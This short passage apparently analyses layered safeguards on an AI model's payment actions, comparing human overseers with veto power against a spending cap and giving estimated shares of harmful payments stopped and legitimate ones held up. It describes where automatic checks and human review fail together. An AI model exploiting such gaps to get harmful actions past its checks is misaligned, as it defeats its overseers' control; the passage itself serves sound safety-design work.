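Adding the 20 overseers to the automatic check, and letting any one of them veto an action, would raise the share of harmful actions stopped only from 89% to about 89.5%, because people rarely refuse the commands that the check misses. A spending cap might be a better addition, because the size of a payment has little to do with why a model misjudges it. If the cap stopped half of what the check missed, the check and the cap together would stop about 94.5% of harmful payments and hold up 5.4% of legitimate ones.
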